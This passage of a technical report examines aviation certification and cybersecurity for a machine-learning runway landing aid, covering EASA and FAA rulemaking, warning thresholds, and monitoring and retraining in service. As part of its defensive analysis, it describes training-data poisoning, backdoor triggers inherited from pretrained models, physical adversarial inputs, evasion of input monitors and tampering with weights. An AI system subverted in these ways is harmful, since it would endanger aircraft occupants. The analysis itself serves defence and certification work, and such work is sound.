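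EASA may have left cybersecurity out because aviation already has security rules. CS 25.1319 covers attacks on the aircraft, and Part-IS covers the organisations that build and operate it. This is a good reason not to repeat the rules on signatures and network protection, but a weaker one for omitting training data, since neither set of rules contains technical requirements for it. EASA seems to recognise this, because according to the minutes it was also considering how to adapt the security material for machine learning, specifically what applicants should do about the data set.

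The omission also leaves EASA's three security objectives without a clear place in the new rules. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking, bases the work on Issue 2 of the concept paper, which contains them. Unless EASA adds the objectives elsewhere, they will remain guidance that it applies project by project.

Some of the proposed rules, including those on tracing data, would still help against attackers. Halldale also quotes EASA as saying that systems in certified environments may not learn during operation, which stops an attacker from retraining a model through the inputs it receives in flight.

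#### The second notice

Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the November notice as the first step of the rulemaking. The second step is to write the general framework into the rules for individual fields, such as aircraft design. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA would issue the notice for this step in 2026.

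There is no sign yet of the second notice. The newest entry in a copy of EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* from the end of May 2026 concerned aerodromes. In September, EASA (2026) summarised its AI work for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities and listed the first notice and the proposed Issue 3, but not the second notice.

It is unclear whether the second notice will deal with security. According to RTCA's minutes, it will add requirements for organisations but none on information security. Yet the terms of reference list Regulation 2023/203, one of the two Part-IS regulations, among the rules EASA intends to amend. The change could be minor and might not come with the second notice. The list omits Regulation 2022/1645, which applies to aircraft designers and producers. Amending only the 2023 regulation would affect airlines and maintenance companies but not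 the design organisation that trains the landing aid's model.

EASA's September paper treats security as part of oversight, suggesting that authorities ask applicants how they protected their data sets and how they will detect cyber threats after deployment. But security is not among the paper's four themes for trustworthy AI, which are assurance, transparency, human oversight and ethics.

Some of the missing detail may come from Slovenski inštitut za standardizacijo's *prEN 18282* (2026), the Slovenian edition of a draft European standard on cybersecurity for AI systems. EASA or SG9 could borrow from it, but because it is written for all industries, they would still need to add severity levels and evidence that suit aircraft certification.

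### The FAA's roadmap and rulemaking committee

The FAA has been more cautious and wanted to begin with low-risk uses. In February 2024, the Aerospace Industries Association compared the two agencies' AI roadmaps and found that they had much in common but that the FAA's draft did not specifically address cybersecurity. The FAA suggested that designers protect against failures such as improper learning. An applicant could include poisoning as a cause of improper learning, but the draft did not direct applicants to consider attacks.

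The FAA also has a Cybersecurity Rulemaking Committee, an advisory group whose work includes emerging technologies. Its recommendations are due in December 2026. Canada's aviation authority and some members of SC-216 participate. RTCA has told those members not to speak for SC-216 and to send SC-216's views through an RTCA representative. The security committees therefore have at least an official way to raise machine learning.

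Any resulting rule is probably years away, since the FAA took eight years to turn its earlier committee's advice on aircraft security into a proposed rule. Until then, an American applicant seeking approval for a machine-learning landing aid would have to agree individually with the FAA on how to secure the aid's training data.

### The landing aid in both processes

The table follows the condition in which the aid shows the runway 50 metres too far left and gives no warning. The SAL is assumed, because the exact rules for setting it are in the paid text of ED-203A.

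| | Safety process | Security process |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Failure condition: errors in the camera system and satellite navigation agree on a false position | Threat condition: an attacker makes both sources agree on a false position |
| Severity | Hazardous | Hazardous |
| Level | DAL C for the model, if EASA accepts satellite navigation as an independent check | SAL 2 for the measures that guard against the attack |
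| Data objectives | Pictures cover the ODD, labels match surveyed positions, and test airports are absent from the training set | Suppliers are trustworthy, few people can change the data, and engineers can detect any change |
| Evidence | Error rates for each condition in the ODD, robustness tests and an analysis of independence | Adversarial tests, a search for triggers, refutation of the signature check and attempts to deceive both sources at once |
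| Owner at the manufacturer | Safety and machine-learning teams | Product security team, with the information security team for the training computers |
| Owner among the committees | WG-63 and S-18 for the condition and DAL, WG-114 and G-34 for the data and model | WG-72 and SC-216 for the aircraft, but no clear owner for the data and model |

The severity is the same in both columns, but the two levels come from different arguments. The argument for the DAL relies on satellite navigation as a backup. Security engineers would be wrong to reduce the SAL because of that backup, since their scenario includes an attack on it.

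The committees have not fully coordinated their work on the last cell. SG9 has started work on the data and model, but its planned report will be advisory. WG-114 seems the best group to take permanent responsibility for this work, because its engineers already specify how to collect, label and check the data, and could add protection against attack to the same procedures. The Aerospace Industries Association's proposal to put data protection under learning assurance would have much the same effect.

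WG-114's members may have less experience than WG-72's of how attackers think, so WG-72 could define the attackers that an applicant must consider, such as a dishonest photo supplier or an employee with access to the labels. WG-114 would then write the data objectives for countering them. WG-63 and S-18 could require applicants to identify which arguments in the safety assessment assume that failures are accidental, so that security engineers know which arguments to examine.

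### Evidence that serves both purposes

Comparing labels with surveyed runway positions can satisfy both the safety and security processes, but only if engineers plan it for both. For safety, they might run the comparison once, when the photographs arrive, and accept the set if nearly all the labels are within two metres. For security, they should run it again just before training, in case somebody has changed a label since. They should also get the survey data directly from the airports and examine every label that fails, however few there are.

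Engineers can measure how well the check works by planting errors in the labels. Suppose a colleague secretly moves 100 labels, and the check finds all of them. By the same calculation as for clean flight tests, its rate of missing such labels is probably below 3%. The machine-learning team can use this result as evidence of data quality, and the security team can use it for IS-03. The result holds only for changes like those the colleague made, so they should include some that an attacker might choose, such as several small shifts in the same direction. The team must restore the correct labels before training.

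Evidence of independence is harder to share. If a manufacturer uses duplicate parts to improve reliability, EASA expects it to confirm the improvement, for instance by checking that the parts' errors are uncorrelated. Suppose the manufacturer adds a second model to the landing aid. Each model misplaces the runway in one picture in 1,000, and both misplace it in about one picture in a million, the rate expected if their errors were independent.

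If two models' accidental errors are uncorrelated, that is good evidence for the safety assessment, but both models could have inherited the same backdoor from a shared pretrained model. They would then fail together whenever the trigger appeared. If the manufacturer also shows that the models were built from different pretrained models and trained on photos from different suppliers, it has evidence for both the safety and security assessments. Separate origins make a shared backdoor less likely and help explain why the accidental errors are uncorrelated.

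A monitor for unfamiliar inputs can also serve both safety and security. EASA expects applicants to detect inputs outside the operational design domain, such as a snow-covered runway if the model has not learned to handle snow. The same monitor may catch a crude attack that makes the image look unusual. However, an attacker may choose a pattern that the monitor does not flag, so the security team has to test it with images designed to evade it.

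### Where the aims conflict

#### Openness and secrecy

Reviewers need to understand the model, and much of the information that helps them would also help an attacker. EASA suggests, for example, that engineers identify the parts of the ODD where the model's errors are largest. If the landing aid does worst on pale concrete runways in low sun, the manufacturer can restrict its use in those conditions or collect more pictures of them. An attacker with the same list would know which runways to try first.

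Operating limits can't be secret, because pilots need to know when not to rely on the aid. The weights, the detailed test results and the pictures that produce the worst errors don't have to be public. The manufacturer could let the authority's specialists examine them on its premises, and could log who had access. An independent laboratory could work under the same conditions.

If review and secrecy still conflict, review should usually take priority. Keeping the weights secret gives only limited protection, but reviewers who can't examine the model may miss a fault or a backdoor that affects every aircraft with the aid.

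The recordings that engineers use to study the aid in service raise a similar problem. EASA wants applicants to protect these data from alteration, but someone could also steal them. Camera images paired with the model's outputs would give a thief some of the information that otherwise requires an oracle attack. Encrypting the recordings would help, as long as accident investigators could get the key.

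#### False warnings and missed attacks

The landing aid's warning threshold is a more direct conflict. Suppose the honest differences between camera and satellite navigation follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of eight metres, and the aid makes one comparison on each approach. If 1,000 aircraft make four landings a day each, the fleet would get these results:

| Warning threshold | False warnings | Largest shift that can escape a warning |
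|---|---|---|
| 25 metres | About seven a day | About 25 metres |
| 35 metres | About one every three weeks | About 35 metres |

The last column assumes that the honest difference is zero at the time of the attack. The edge of a 45-metre-wide runway is 22.5 metres from the centreline, so an undetected attack could put the aim point just beyond the edge with the 25-metre threshold and well into the grass with the 35-metre one. Safety engineers might prefer 35 metres to avoid needless go-arounds, while security engineers might want a threshold below 25 metres.

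The two groups can't set a separate threshold for each process, because the aid has only one. Averaging several comparisons could reduce the random differences and allow a lower threshold, but it would delay the warning. A more accurate camera would help both groups. If neither is practical, the manufacturer could limit the aid to wider runways or require pilots to confirm the runway by eye at a greater height. Either restriction would have to appear in both assessments, so that nobody later removes it to make the aid more useful without repeating the security analysis.

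## Monitoring and updating models in service

The engineers set the landing aid's warning threshold using measurements from before the aircraft entered service. After that, airports repaint runways, cameras age, and attackers learn more about the system, so somebody has to monitor the model's performance and correct it when necessary. Two standards cover security at this stage. ED-204A/DO-355A deals with keeping an aircraft secure, and ED-206/DO-392 deals with handling security events. WG-72 and SC-216 wrote both before aviation had a machine-learning standard, so applying them to a model takes some interpretation.

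### What airlines have to do

ED-204A/DO-355A, *Information Security Guidance for Continued Airworthiness* (RTCA, 2020), applies once an aircraft has its type certificate. Its scope covers operation, support, maintenance, administration and decommissioning. It includes ground support equipment, such as maintenance laptops, and the ground information systems connected with the aircraft's security. An airline that hires another company for this work remains responsible for it.

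The standard is for sale, but the FAA's *Operational Authorization of Aircraft Network Security Program* (2023) is free and draws on it. An airline needs FAA authorisation to fly an aircraft whose special condition includes security instructions for operators. The airline notifies the agency at least 90 days before delivery and writes an aircraft network security programme based on the manufacturer's instructions. The programme specifies who can use data loaders and signing keys, how mechanics exchange parts, and how staff respond to a suspected attack. When the manufacturer revises its instructions, the airline generally has 30 days to update the programme.

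For the landing aid, the manufacturer would need to add instructions about the model, such as which pictures to record and how to check the version of the weights. An airline shouldn't test the model by trying to fool it on its own aircraft, because the FAA warns that independent tests that tamper with a certified system could make the aircraft unairworthy. An airline that suspected a backdoor could instead send its recorded pictures to the manufacturer, which could try possible triggers on a copy of the model on the ground.

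#### The FAA and EASA on DO-355A

The two authorities use the standard differently, according to RTCA's minutes of the December 2025 plenary. The FAA said in a slide that it expects a completed DO-355A checklist when an airline first submits its programme. EASA reiterated that ED-204A is a collection of proposed measures, which airlines should apply only if the manufacturer asks. The FAA's expectation also seems stricter than its circular, which allows DO-355 as an alternative to the circular's guidance but doesn't require it.

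EASA's approach makes sense in principle because the manufacturer knows which measures its design relies on, but it works only if the manufacturer's instructions are complete. In June 2025, according to RTCA minutes (2025), an EASA representative suggested that many manufacturers don't give operators sufficient instructions. Boeing said that many assumptions made about operators during product development had not been validated, though work to correct this had begun. A Southwest representative said that security information from Honeywell, an equipment supplier, gets lost before it reaches airlines.

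The supplier of a runway detector could therefore warn the aircraft manufacturer about a weakness without any airline hearing of it. The FAA's checklist might show that familiar kinds of instructions are missing, but it is unlikely to cover camera images because it is based on a 2020 standard. Under either approach, the manufacturer would have to work out what the model needs.

DO-355B is due in September 2027 under RTCA's work programme. The revision is meant to clarify responsibilities and add objectives. RTCA and EUROCAE recorded that the committees chose the date partly to avoid running several consultations at once. In December 2025 the subgroup had still not settled the revision's scope.

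### Reporting security events

EUROCAE's *Guidance on Security Event Management* (ED-206, 2022) helps manufacturers, suppliers and operators write procedures for identifying, reporting and responding to security events that affect or could affect safety. In Europe, according to the training company Sassofia's *Cyber Security Initial Airworthiness Role and Purpose of AMC 20-42*, operators report such events to the aircraft's designer, which analyses them and notifies EASA if they make the aircraft unsafe.

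In the United States, airlines may not use the ordinary service difficulty report for a security event, because its 96-hour reporting period is too long. ED-206A/DO-392A, due in March 2027, will add performance requirements for reporting and clearer timelines.

Reporting deadlines are a problem when the cause of an event is not yet known. At the June 2025 meeting, one member suggested that reporting too many events is acceptable if organisations can withdraw a report once analysis shows that the event was below the reporting threshold. This would suit machine learning well. For example, if a model misplaced a runway, an airline could report a possible attack within hours and withdraw the report if it found that the airport had repainted its markings.

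### Telling drift, malfunction and attack apart

Suppose the landing aid's log shows that the camera and satellite navigation disagreed by 30 metres and that the pilots got a warning. The same entry could result from *drift*, a malfunction such as a faulty camera, or an attack. Drift means that the world has changed since the engineers collected the training data, while the aircraft still works as designed.

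| Cause | Example | Likely pattern in the fleet | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | New greenhouses beside a runway | Many aircraft, one airport | Pictures and local records show when the scenery changed |
| Malfunction | Water in a camera housing | One aircraft, many airports | The errors stop when a mechanic replaces the camera |
| Attack on the input | Pale sheets laid out in a field | Many aircraft, one airport, perhaps only at certain times | Pictures show an object that nobody can explain |
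| Attack on the installed weights | An altered file | Every aircraft that loaded the file | The file's hash differs from the approved one |

A hash check would not detect a backdoor planted before the supplier signed the model. The backdoor's effects would probably look like an attack on the input, because the errors would occur only on inputs containing the trigger.

The timing of the errors is weak evidence of whether drift or an attack caused them. Drift is often gradual, but an airport can repaint a runway overnight, and an attacker could move a false marking slightly further each week.

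#### Comparing aircraft

With the 25-metre threshold, the hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft gets about seven false warnings a day from 4,000 landings. If those landings are spread evenly over 40 airports, some airport would have three or more warnings in a day by chance about once a month, but five or more only about once in 50 years. If five aircraft report a disagreement at the same airport in one day, analysts should look for a local cause.

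An airline with 20 aircraft makes too few landings to see such a pattern quickly. The manufacturer would need to combine records from all its customers, including which version of the weights each aircraft used.

Machine learning may also help sort through the logs. The Aerospace Industries Association says its members and airlines worked with an FAA research programme and found ways to reduce false positives when analysing aircraft logs. The detailed reports are restricted.

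#### Replaying the pictures

If the aircraft recorded its camera images, engineers can run them through a verified copy of the model on the ground. If the copy finds the runway correctly, the problem is probably in the aircraft's computer, software or model weights. If it makes the same mistake as the model on the aircraft, the cause is in the images. A faulty camera may leave the same blur at every airport, while an object in the scenery appears at only one.

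Engineers can then edit a suspicious object out of the pictures and run the model on them again. If the error disappears, the object probably caused it. But greenhouses and an attacker's sheets can look alike from the air, so someone may have to visit the field to find out whether the object was part of an attack.

Keeping every picture would take 4.8 terabytes of storage a day across the fleet, because a two-minute approach produces 1.2 gigabytes at ten one-megabyte pictures a second. Keeping only the approaches with warnings and a random 1% of the rest would reduce the total to about 56 gigabytes a day. The random sample matters because an attacker who deceives both the camera and satellite navigation may cause no warning. Heavy compression would save more space, but it could erase the slight pixel changes that fooled the model.

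The June 2025 minutes mention a requirement to collect and store logs for 90 days. That is too short to compare a camera system's logs from one winter with those from the previous one, so the manufacturer should ask airlines to keep a sample of the logs for longer.

#### Protecting the evidence

The FAA expects airlines to analyse security logs for anomalies and considers it good practice to make two copies, one for immediate analysis and one that stays unaltered. If the aircraft signs each entry and includes the hash of the previous one, the airline can detect a deleted entry because the hash in the next entry will not match the entry now before it.

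As with training records, an intruder who controls the computer can still falsify the log, so the aircraft should send its records elsewhere as soon as possible. In December 2025, a EUROCAE group on virtual flight recorders presented the security committees with a design for authenticated records that are sent in near real time and that nobody can change afterwards. A similar system could protect the landing aid's logs.

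### Correcting a model

Engineers can trace the effects of a corrected line of code, but retraining a model with 20 million weights can change all of them. The retrained model might now find a runway beside greenhouses but miss another runway that the old model found, so engineers have to verify it as a new item.

If the new model must again be shown to fail in fewer than one in 100,000 approaches, it needs to complete about 300,000 test approaches without a failure. A computer that processes 1,000 pictures a second could replay them in about 100 hours. Collecting them would take the fleet 75 days, even if it recorded every landing and every approach counted as an independent test.

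Security specialists usually want a faster correction, because attackers can exploit a known weakness until it is fixed. One committee member noted in June 2025 that less critical vulnerabilities in ordinary IT are often simply patched. An EASA representative advised starting with a change impact analysis for older aircraft equipment, followed by a risk assessment and a discussion with the authorities about suitable security measures.

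A manufacturer may be able to act before it has a corrected model. Under the general principles of AMC 20-42, EASA allows a vulnerability to remain if nobody can exploit it to create a hazard. The options below are for the landing aid, and the times are rough estimates.

| Option | Time | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the ODD | Hours to days | The weakness appears only in the excluded conditions, and pilots can recognise them |
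| Disable the function | Hours to days | The aircraft is safe without the aid, and switching it off doesn't disturb other systems |
| Add a monitor | Weeks to months | The monitor catches the weakness, raises few false alarms and can't easily be fooled itself |
| Retrain | Months | Most of the learning assurance again, plus tests against the original attack |

Restricting the ODD is the best first step if the engineers understand the weakness. If only one runway is affected, the manufacturer can tell pilots not to use the aid there. But if an attacker can lay out the same sheets at any airport, he can respond to a ban at one runway by moving to another, so the manufacturer should disable the aid until it has a better remedy.

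Disabling the aid also carries a risk when pilots rely on it as a backup for satellite navigation. An attacker might even provoke the shutdown before jamming satellite signals. The safety assessment therefore has to show what pilots would use instead.

Adding a monitor can restore the function sooner than retraining the model. It also leaves the weights unchanged, so the existing evidence about the model still applies. A monitor suits a weakness that engineers can describe precisely, such as a known pattern of rectangles. An attacker may learn to evade it, so it is a poor permanent fix for a general weakness.

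Retraining can remove the weakness itself, but it gives an attacker another chance to poison the data. If the manufacturer retrains on pictures from service and labels them automatically, an attacker could stage scenes, hoping they would end up in the training set. Forged satellite signals could also make the automatic labels wrong. Engineers should label the new pictures from survey data and inspect any that come from a suspected attack.

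### Getting the new weights onto the aircraft

Two retrained models a year would mean 2,000 loads across the hypothetical fleet. Each load would pass through the stage between airline and aircraft, where the committees found that requirements for data loader controls were missing. An attacker could alter the corrected weights on a maintenance laptop unless the aircraft checks their signature, as with the display software in the earlier example.

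#### Signatures and ground equipment

Airlines wrote to the committees about checking signatures themselves. The June 2025 minutes record that manufacturers are beginning to sign their software, but raise the question of whether suppliers' tools can verify the signatures. Airlines with aircraft from several manufacturers may have to handle different signing methods, and the Aerospace Industries Association reports discussions about a single tool for all of them. According to one member, DO-355 can't prescribe a signature format but can specify what information is relevant.

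Some older aircraft computers can't check a cryptographic signature, so other equipment has to check it before loading. This leaves the connection between that equipment and the aircraft unprotected. An EASA representative suggested that other technical measures may be needed to compensate if signing isn't possible yet.

Members discussed a piece of ground equipment that interacts with the aircraft's data loader but doesn't meet DO-355, and blamed poor communication between manufacturers, airlines and equipment providers. Such a device could alter a model's new weights before they reach the aircraft. Loading over wifi could speed up corrections but would need its own protection against intruders. An airline standards group is updating its specification for this method.

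The landing aid's images may leave the aircraft through the loader, where the committees also found requirements missing. Someone could exploit that gap to remove evidence of an attack or add false images to the retraining data.

#### Databases

A Honeywell representative pointed out in June 2025 that the current documents don't address databases adequately. Another member replied that ED-204A/DO-355A briefly mentions them but might need to be clearer. A model's weights are a list of numbers, so an airline could easily treat them as a database and apply weaker controls than it would to software. The manufacturer can prevent this by delivering the weights as a software part, with a part number and a signature.

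The landing aid may also use a database, such as a list of runway widths, to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway. If the list gives 45 metres for a runway that is 60 metres wide, the aid will calculate that the aircraft is 25% closer than it is. An outdated entry would have the same effect as a malicious one, and either could look like a fault in the model. Investigators should therefore check the database before anyone retrains the model.

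#### Old weights on spare parts

While mechanics install an update across the fleet, some aircraft will fly with the old weights and others with the new. Even after they finish, a spare computer from a shared pool may contain the old version. The FAA has airlines include pooled and borrowed parts in their security programmes. For the landing aid, this should mean checking the weights whenever a mechanic replaces the computer.
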